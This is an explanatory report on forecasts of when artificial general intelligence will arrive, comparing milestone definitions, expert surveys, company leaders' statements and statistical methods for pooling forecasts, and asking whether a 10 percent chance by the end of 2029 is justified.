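# How soon leading AI researchers and expert forecasters expect AGI, and whether a 10 percent chance within a few years is justified

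## What an AGI forecast says and how to read one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most or all cognitive work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that it would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029 (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Forecasting AGI has since become a small field that uses surveys of thousands of AI researchers, panels of forecasters chosen for their accuracy on other questions, prediction markets and mathematical models.

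The results differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, proven forecasters and the public. The median expert's answer was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that it would more likely than not arrive in 2027.

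The 23-year gap between the two forecasts overstates the disagreement, because the two groups were forecasting different events, they made their forecasts half a year apart, and each number comes with a condition. Some disagreement remains after accounting for these differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Language models largely drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it.

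### One year stands in for a whole curve

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of picking one. Forecasters usually show this as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off at the probability the forecaster gives to AGI ever arriving. The median year is where the curve passes 50 percent, and the 10 percent year is where it passes 10 percent. Someone with a median of 2050 therefore gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, but you can't tell from the median how much of that probability falls before 2030.

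Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both have a median year of 2045 for AGI. Ana thinks there is a 25 percent chance that present methods are enough and, if so, a 40 percent chance that they produce AGI by the end of 2029. Otherwise she expects a long wait for new ideas, so her probability of AGI by the end of 2029 is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 percent. Ben thinks researchers will work steadily through a known list of problems over about two decades. He gives a 1 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and a 90 percent chance by 2060, while Ana gives 60 percent by 2060. Both forecasts would appear in a headline as "AGI in 2045", although Ana's probability for the next three years is ten times Ben's.

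Real forecasts can be just as lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the full automation of coding a 10 percent chance by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. The gap between the first two dates is five years, compared with more than fifty between the last two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

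A group's curve also calls for caution, because no member of the group drew it. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent supplied three points. Half named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

Averaging matters most in the early years, where a minority with high probabilities can raise the group's average. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who were asked for a probability for the first ten years, the mean was 18 percent and the middle answer was 10 percent. At least 15 percent answered zero, and about as many answered 50 percent or more. Both summaries are valid, but the middle answer better reflects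 the typical researcher's view of the near term. Adamczewski also advises against publishing a median year by itself and recommends giving at least two points on the curve, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20 and 80 percent.

### Different events under one name

Seven milestones recur in the forecasts. AI Impacts asked about two, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its own definition of AGI for LEAP. About 1,900 people have contributed to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that sets four tests. A prediction market of the same name on Manifold reproduces those tests in full. The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the word AGI and uses the narrower terms Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating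 AI (TED-AI). The table below includes a plain-language test for the Automated Coder from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Milestone | What must be possible | Physical work? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | No | 5% of the company's computing power |
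| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No | 1% of the company's computing power, besides the coder's 5% |
| TED-AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work; in the model, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs | No | Half of US computing power for AI must be enough for any tenth of those jobs |
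| LEAP's AGI | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| Metaculus's AGI | One unified system passes four tests: conversation, model-car assembly, exam questions and programming | Yes | None |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than the workers |
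| FAOL | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than the workers |

HLMI and FAOL have the broadest scope. They cover plumbing and surgery as well as office work, and they also require the machine to cost less than the worker's wage. AI Impacts exempted only the aspects of HLMI tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. TED-AI sets the highest skill standard among the non-physical milestones because it compares the machine with top experts. LEAP compares the machine with a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues by 2025 standards.

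The Metaculus question requires a system to pass four tests. It must convince judges that it is human for two hours while they try to expose it as a machine, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 75 percent in every subject of a broad question set and 90 percent on average, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* fairly criticizes these tests as both too strict and too lax. The robotics needed to assemble the model could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs. But none of the tests involves long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

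Part of the likely order follows from the definitions. An SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it cannot come first, and the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI after both. LEAP's AGI belongs near TED-AI. It could come a little earlier because the standard of skill is lower, or later because the system must be available to buy at a tolerable price. HLMI and FAOL should come last. The surveyed researchers' median dates are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although the two should come close together because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, staying human, or may not have thought the questions through. The second explanation is a reason to trust both dates less.

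How long the step from SAR to TED-AI would take is disputed. An SAR is not by itself AGI, because it may be superb at AI research and poor at law or medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the gap to be short because a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues appear to agree, since they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that evidence of faster AI research is only evidence about AI research. People with long timelines usually argue that progress in other fields depends on things a better researcher cannot speed up much, such as collecting data in those fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible without claiming to have settled it. Treating the forecast of an SAR in 2027 as a forecast of AGI therefore requires a further assumption about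 how long this step takes.

Even the same label can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues point out that an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used HLMI to mean machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

### The conditions attached

AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would go on without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Conditions like these are reasonable, since a specialist in machine learning has no special insight into wars or legislation. They also raise the number, because they exclude the futures in which AGI comes late for outside reasons. To recover the plain probability, the reader has to add those futures back:

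P(event) = P(event if the condition holds) × P(condition holds) + P(event if it fails) × P(condition fails)

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives an SAR a 55 percent chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 20 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut the probability of an SAR to 20 percent. The overall probability is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 48 percent. Accounting for a slowdown can therefore move a forecast from "more likely than not" to below even odds with no change of view about the technology. A slowdown is plausible enough that forecasters need to consider it. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, and Mowshowitz notes that timelines would lengthen if the laboratories or governments agreed to limit the pace.

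Accidental disruption matters less over a short period. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) treats war, pandemic and economic depression as a separate hurdle, and puts the chance of a once-a-century event at about 20 percent over 20 years. With five such events, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Over three years, the same arithmetic gives roughly 3 percent for a single event and 14 percent for at least one of five, and not every disaster would stop AI research. Assuming that science continues undisrupted can therefore change a forecast for 2047 considerably but has little effect on one for 2029.

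LEAP's 2050 has a condition of a different sort. The panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then the year in which they expected it if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80 percent. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' plain probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer to 40 percent than to 50, and their unconditional median lies some years later. (The multiplication is rough, because the two medians may come from different people.)

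### A capability and its spread

When AI Impacts asked respondents when they expected HLMI, it told them, "Think feasibility, not adoption". Many public arguments about AGI confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people then build it into widely used products and workflows; and only later does it measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

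Electricity is the usual precedent for a long gap. Productivity gains in American manufacturing as a whole came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this lag will apply to AI. Their doubt is reasonable because companies deliver software over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. But law, regulation or strategy may keep a finished system inside the company that made it.

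The milestones fall at different stages. An SAR could exist for months before outsiders knew of it. The Metaculus date is the day someone publicly describes the successful system. For LEAP, the system must be on the market and more than half of the panel must agree that it is AGI, so panelists have to allow for the time before it goes on sale and the time experts take to change their minds. These delays explain some of the gap between LEAP's dates and the AI Futures Project's, but they can hardly account for decades.

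### Why "a few years" needs a date

According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were saying at the start of 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years, which means by the beginning of 2030. If someone repeats that forecast in December 2026, the deadline moves to December 2031, and a forecast whose deadline keeps moving can never be proved wrong. This report therefore uses "a few years" to mean by the end of 2029, about three years from now. That date is also practical because many forecasters already give probabilities for AGI before 2030.

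The exact cut-off date also matters. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast, the probability rises by an average of eight percentage points a year between mid-2027 and mid-2032. When a forecast rises that steeply, moving the deadline by a year can move the probability from one side of 10 percent to the other.

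## Leading researchers who expect AGI within a few years

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. That puts it between late 2028 and late 2029, just inside the end-of-2029 deadline. Few well-known researchers are so specific. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, usually makes his forecasts conditional on present trends continuing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, talks mostly about how little time remains to prepare. The press presents all three as predicting that AGI is close, but only Hassabis gave an expected date, and he attached no probability to it.

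### Dates, conditions and warnings

Hassabis said "It's soon" in the October interview, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same interview. The definition leaves out physical work and sets no limit on cost, so a system could meet it and still be too expensive to replace an office worker.

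Hassabis's estimate shortened during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he expected AGI in three to five years, give or take a year. 澎湃新闻 partly attributes the latest change to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. Its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier AI model, on the hardest cases of predicting how a drug molecule binds to a protein. This result is good evidence about AI in biology, but a specialised system can improve a great deal without any gain in general ability, so it is weak evidence about AGI.

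Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which is a far higher standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but might also be "considerably further out". He made a much stronger claim in the same essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if the exponential trend continues, AI will overtake humans at "essentially everything" within a few years at most. The two claims are consistent because Amodei says the trend's continuation "is not certain".

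By June, Amodei was more confident about what would follow if scaling laws held, meaning that AI models kept improving regularly with more computing power. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the laws held for "only a year or two longer". The overall probability also depends on how likely they are to hold. If "likely" means 70 percent, for example, and the scaling laws have a 70 percent chance of holding for two more years, the chance of reaching powerful AI this way by mid-2028 is 49 percent.

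| Speaker | Date | Statement | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Could be one to two years, or considerably longer | Early 2027 at the soonest, with no latest date |
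| Amodei | June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if they hold |

The calendar dates show that Hassabis has changed his mind. Between June and October, he moved the later end of his range forward by more than a year and a half. Repeating "three to five years" would have moved it four months later. The dates implied by Amodei's "year or two" moved about five months later between January and June, although his wording became firmer.

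Amodei later wrote, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described AI as overtaking humans "in domain after domain". In both essays he calls for developers to slow down. If governments and companies took that advice, powerful AI would arrive later than his conditional forecasts imply.

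Hinton's warnings are easier to misread. In November 2026, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covered the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Hinton handed over to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". A day earlier, a Danish article, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), had the headline that AI would kill us in three years. Hinton's more detailed remarks that autumn were about preparation. In an interview on 6 October, he said he thought perhaps one or two years remained to put regulation and safety testing in place, according to a Chinese account, *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026). He also told the *Guardian* that humanity would find out within a decade, if not sooner, whether it could manage the risks (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*).

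Neither remark predicts when AGI will arrive. Someone who gave AGI a 10 percent chance by the end of 2029 could make both, since a 10 percent chance of something so dangerous may be reason enough to hurry. Forecasts that contain the words "as soon as" need the same caution, because the phrase describes the early end of a forecast's range. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported under its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the full automation of coding could have produced the headline "as soon as 2027", although his median was mid-2032.

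Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is one of the few prominent researchers to have stated a median. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, a date he had kept for more than a decade. He defines AGI as a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people typically can, a lower standard than Amodei's. Also in 2023, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, each gave a range of about 5 to 20 years for AI to surpass human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel the same range in November 2025 for a system that learns as well as a human. He expects AGI sooner than most surveyed researchers do, but his range starts in late 2030, which is later than "a few years" as defined here.

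Other company researchers have spoken about narrower events. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman added that the company might fail to do so. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and it is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher than to AGI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years, or by the end of 2028.

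In July 2026 Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei were among 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that nobody could predict exactly how much this would accelerate progress. The number of signatures shows that the concern is common inside the companies, but the statement contains no date, so we can't tell from it how many signatories expect AGI by the end of 2029.

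### How forecasts moved between 2023 and 2026

Statements like these are hard to compare over time because the wording and the event being predicted keep changing. People who have published at least two precise forecasts provide a better record. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts fifteen such forecasts, fourteen by named people or groups and one by FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI forecasting tools. The chart includes Amodei, Hassabis and Bengio, as well as independent forecasters and the Metaculus community. The author says most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them.

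The chart defines AGI for every forecaster as machines being able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, though the author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. It also rounds the dates when the forecasts were made to four points: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. It therefore shows whether people's forecasts moved earlier or later more reliably than it shows by how much.

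Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025 several moved theirs later, including Amodei, the Metaculus community, Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 expected AGI sooner than before, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic.

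In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said they had lengthened their forecasts in 2025 because people had come to "realise how jagged AI performance is" (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). By "jagged" he meant that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. Most definitions of AGI require competence at almost everything, so a few stubborn weaknesses could delay it for years after AI has mastered most tasks.

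Published accounts of Kokotajlo's forecast can quickly go out of date. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to code fully autonomously in 2027. He later wrote that progress was going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and his revised forecast put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. News articles were still repeating 2034 in the autumn of 2026, but by November his group considered a Superhuman AI Researcher more likely than not in 2027.

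Even in January, Kokotajlo was very uncertain about the 2034 date. He gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2195. A forecaster with a range that wide can move the median by several years after a few months of surprising results without being inconsistent.

The shift in early 2026 is evidence that AI progress exceeded expectations, but the fifteen forecasters' updates are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence. The forecasters read one another's work and reacted to the same model releases, so they may all have been responding to the same news. They also reversed direction in 2025, which is a reason not to assume the latest trend will continue. Anyone who expects to shorten their forecast next month already has a reason to shorten it today, so, as FutureSearch points out, a rational forecaster should not be able to predict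 the direction of their next update.

### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

In February 2026, before much of that year's AI progress, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The summit is a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly.

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. It must be able to do each of these jobs better and more cheaply than human workers, but nobody needs to have adopted it yet. This definition is harder to meet than the cognitive ones that Hassabis and LEAP use, because it includes many manual jobs, but easier to meet than HLMI, which covers every task.

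All 59 gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, and 48 also gave their 25 percent year.

| | 25 percent chance | 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028–2031 | 2031–2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026–2040 | 2027–2045 |

A respondent who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at somewhat less than 25 percent. The typical attendee therefore gave AGI well over a 10 percent chance within a few years, but only 22 percent of attendees thought it as likely as not by 2030. Several said they would have given earlier dates for cognitive work alone. One estimated a difference of one to three years and expected robots to be the limiting factor.

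Half of the medians fell within five years of each other, but each respondent may still be very uncertain. Each median is the midpoint of one person's probability distribution, which may be nearly as wide as Kokotajlo's.

Selection is a more serious problem. Someone who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, and is less likely to be invited to a meeting about them. Critics also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. One critic guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking about AI safety and threats to human survival. The survey is therefore good evidence of what people in this circle believe, but not of how common the belief is among experts in general.

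### Why they expect it soon

People who work at the leading companies see new models before they are released, so outsiders who judge only by released products are always somewhat out of date. 80,000 Hours considers this early access the best reason to give some weight to the views of the companies' leaders, despite their obvious interest in promoting their products. In support of the July statement, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence.

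This advantage is worth less the further ahead a forecast looks. Seeing an unreleased model helps a lot in forecasting the next six months, but a forecast for 2029 depends on models that nobody has built yet. Insiders are surprised too. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, had worked on capability evaluations for three years when he signed the statement, and he called the recent pace of progress "a shock". He had expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, likewise found that company leaders had recently been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress.

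Much of Amodei's case rests on how long the trend has lasted. He argues that scaling laws have held for more than a decade and that betting against them has repeatedly been a mistake. In four years, AI models went from barely writing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Amodei sees similar gains in biology, mathematics, law and other fields. In January he also cited the evaluator METR, which had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take humans about four hours half the time. On this view, developers can reach AGI without a new discovery, by applying more computing power to the methods that have worked so far.

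The weak point of this argument is the word "everything", because a trend in the abilities that researchers measure is weak evidence about the ones they don't, which may improve more slowly. A model could keep getting better at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and remain unreliable at managing a project for a year or learning an unfamiliar job from colleagues. People who expect AGI soon reply that later models have often closed the gaps that people pointed to in earlier ones. For the trend to produce AGI by the end of 2029, every important gap has to close within three years.

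That is why automated research matters so much to these forecasts. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress need not continue at its past rate. Suppose that the rate of progress grows by a constant factor g each year. The amount of progress made in T years, measured in years of work at the starting rate, is then:

D = (g^T − 1) / ln g

If AGI is 20 years away at the starting rate of progress, and that rate grows by 50 percent a year (g = 1.5), AGI arrives in about five and a half years. If it is only six years away at the starting rate, it arrives in about three. With growth of 10 percent a year, it arrives in about eleven years and nearly five, respectively. A person who believes in strong acceleration can therefore expect AGI fairly soon even while accepting a sceptic's view of how much work remains. Both the remaining work and the growth rate are guesses in this example, and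 nobody can measure the remaining work directly.

Hinton has described a small instance of such acceleration in his own work. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same cycle used to take about a week, according to 虎嗅网. But Hinton still had to choose the problem and interpret the results, drawing on decades of experience. If those steps stay with humans, they will soon take up most of the time, and speeding up the rest further will add little. Computing power could impose a similar limit, since a laboratory can test only as many ideas as its chips allow. People who expect AGI within a few years are counting on AI learning to make the judgements humans now make, and on companies building or saving enough computing power to test the resulting ideas.

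## What large surveys of AI researchers find

Company leaders and people who attend AI safety meetings are a small and unusual part of the field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to learn what AI researchers in general expect. Each time, it invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their speciality, and asked nearly the same questions.

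The 2016 and 2022 surveys recruited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people took part. In 2023 it expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. They offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased the number of replies. The typical respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

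When AI Impacts asks researchers about dates, it randomly assigns some to name the year by which an event has a set chance of happening, and others to give the chance that it happens by a set year. Any large difference between the two groups' answers therefore comes from the wording.

### How the dates have moved

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the first and 2060 in the second. In the 2023 survey it moved up to 2047, and the year for a 10 percent chance moved from 2029 to 2027. For full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning the automation of every occupation, the year for a 50 percent chance moved from 2164 to 2116, and researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent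 chance by 2037.

The most likely cause of the jump is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, but this does not explain the jump, because authors from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the whole 2023 sample.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as writing a hit song or folding laundry, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average, though eleven moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room for change, but the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. Researchers seem to have revised their general outlook far more than their view of any specific task, which suggests that few of them estimate a date for HLMI by adding up the steps that lead to it.

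AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the results of the December 2024 survey. Its subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought", but respondents answered before any of the progress of 2025 and 2026. Todd notes that their median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was about 2054, and that by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. The surveys therefore record what the field used to believe. The 2023 survey is the easiest to examine closely, because its raw answers are public.

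### From three answers to one curve

To fit a curve to each person's three answers, AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves common in the study of waiting times, whose shape depends on two numbers. A computer adjusts those numbers until the curve F passes as close as possible to the three points. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for waits of t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, the computer minimises:

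(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

AI Impacts then averages the curves of all N respondents, year by year:

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

AI Impacts reads the published median year and 10 percent year off G.

Averaging forecasts can produce an early 10 percent year even when most respondents expect a late date. Suppose ten researchers answer in 2023. Two give HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2027 and a 95 percent chance by 2060. The other eight give it no chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. The average is 10 percent for 2027 and 59 percent for 2060. The group's 10 percent year is therefore 2027, although eight of the ten thought HLMI impossible by then. Its median year falls a little before 2060.

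The real answers were less lopsided. The table shows the median answer to each question in the 2023 survey, as Adamczewski reports it. The ranges in brackets leave out the lowest and highest 15 percent of answers.

| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |
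| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10–95%) | 10% (0–60%) |

Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 10 percent chance of HLMI was five years, or late 2028. That is only about a year later than the published 10 percent year for the whole group, so the early date was a typical opinion in this half of the sample. Respondents who gave probabilities were more cautious, and their median answer was a 10 percent chance within ten years, or by late 2033. Averaging made the group's date earlier mainly by giving weight to the minority of these respondents who thought HLMI was as likely as not within those ten years.

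Adamczewski found that more than 15 percent of the gamma curves fit extremely poorly, but that replacing them all with flexible curves that match every answer exactly hardly changed the group's curve. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent.

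The method of pooling matters much more. An analyst can take the median probability for each year instead of the average, so that a few very high answers no longer pull the result up. The pooled curve then starts lower and later rises faster. Adamczewski also combined HLMI and FAOL, reasoning that they describe nearly the same event.

| Milestone | Pooling method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
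|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median is 2110 here and 2116 in the published paper because Adamczewski wrote new code for the analysis.)

The original HLMI curve passes 10 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 percent by the end of 2029. The combined curve does not reach 20 percent until 2048. Because both curves come from the same survey, advocates of either short or long timelines could quote it accurately.

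Adamczewski does not claim that the median is the right way to pool, and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". Another method, which has better theoretical support in some circumstances, converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean. This method is more sensitive than the ordinary average to differences between small probabilities. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, the results are 5.05 and 1.0 percent. But a single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero, and many respondents gave that answer. An analyst using this method would have to decide what small probability a "0 percent" stands for, and the result would depend heavily on that choice.

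Pooling also hides how deeply researchers disagree. The narrow band around the curve in the published graphs shows only how precisely the survey estimates the average. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph. Asked how likely it was that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1 percent chance and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. Few of them seem to know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 percent answered "a lot".

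### Two ways of asking, two different dates

The pooled median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 among people who named years and 2057 among people who gave probabilities, or 17 and 34 years after the survey. The published median of 2047 falls between the two because AI Impacts gives both forms of the question equal weight.

The form of the question also changes answers about ordinary jobs, so the strangeness of HLMI is not the cause. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. When it asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

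Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers. Each may bias people differently. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years have a long period to spread probability over, and someone who has never considered the matter may start low and work up. People asked for the year when the chance reaches 10 percent have to assume that it will get there at some point, and may be led to name a date not far off. The effect is large enough that the typical respondent's chance of HLMI by the end of 2029 is above 10 percent among people who named years and below 10 percent among people who gave probabilities.

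In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses. She explains that AI Impacts keeps asking in several ways so that readers can see how much the wording matters. She adds that wide disagreement means most individual forecasts are inaccurate, but doesn't show that the group's pooled forecast is a bad one. Her point holds for errors that scatter in both directions, but it is less reassuring if the wording shifts everyone's answer the same way.

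### All tasks, but not all occupations

The gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is a bigger puzzle, since the two should arrive close together. The median year for FAOL was more than sixty years after the median year for HLMI in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* introduced the 2023 results as "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

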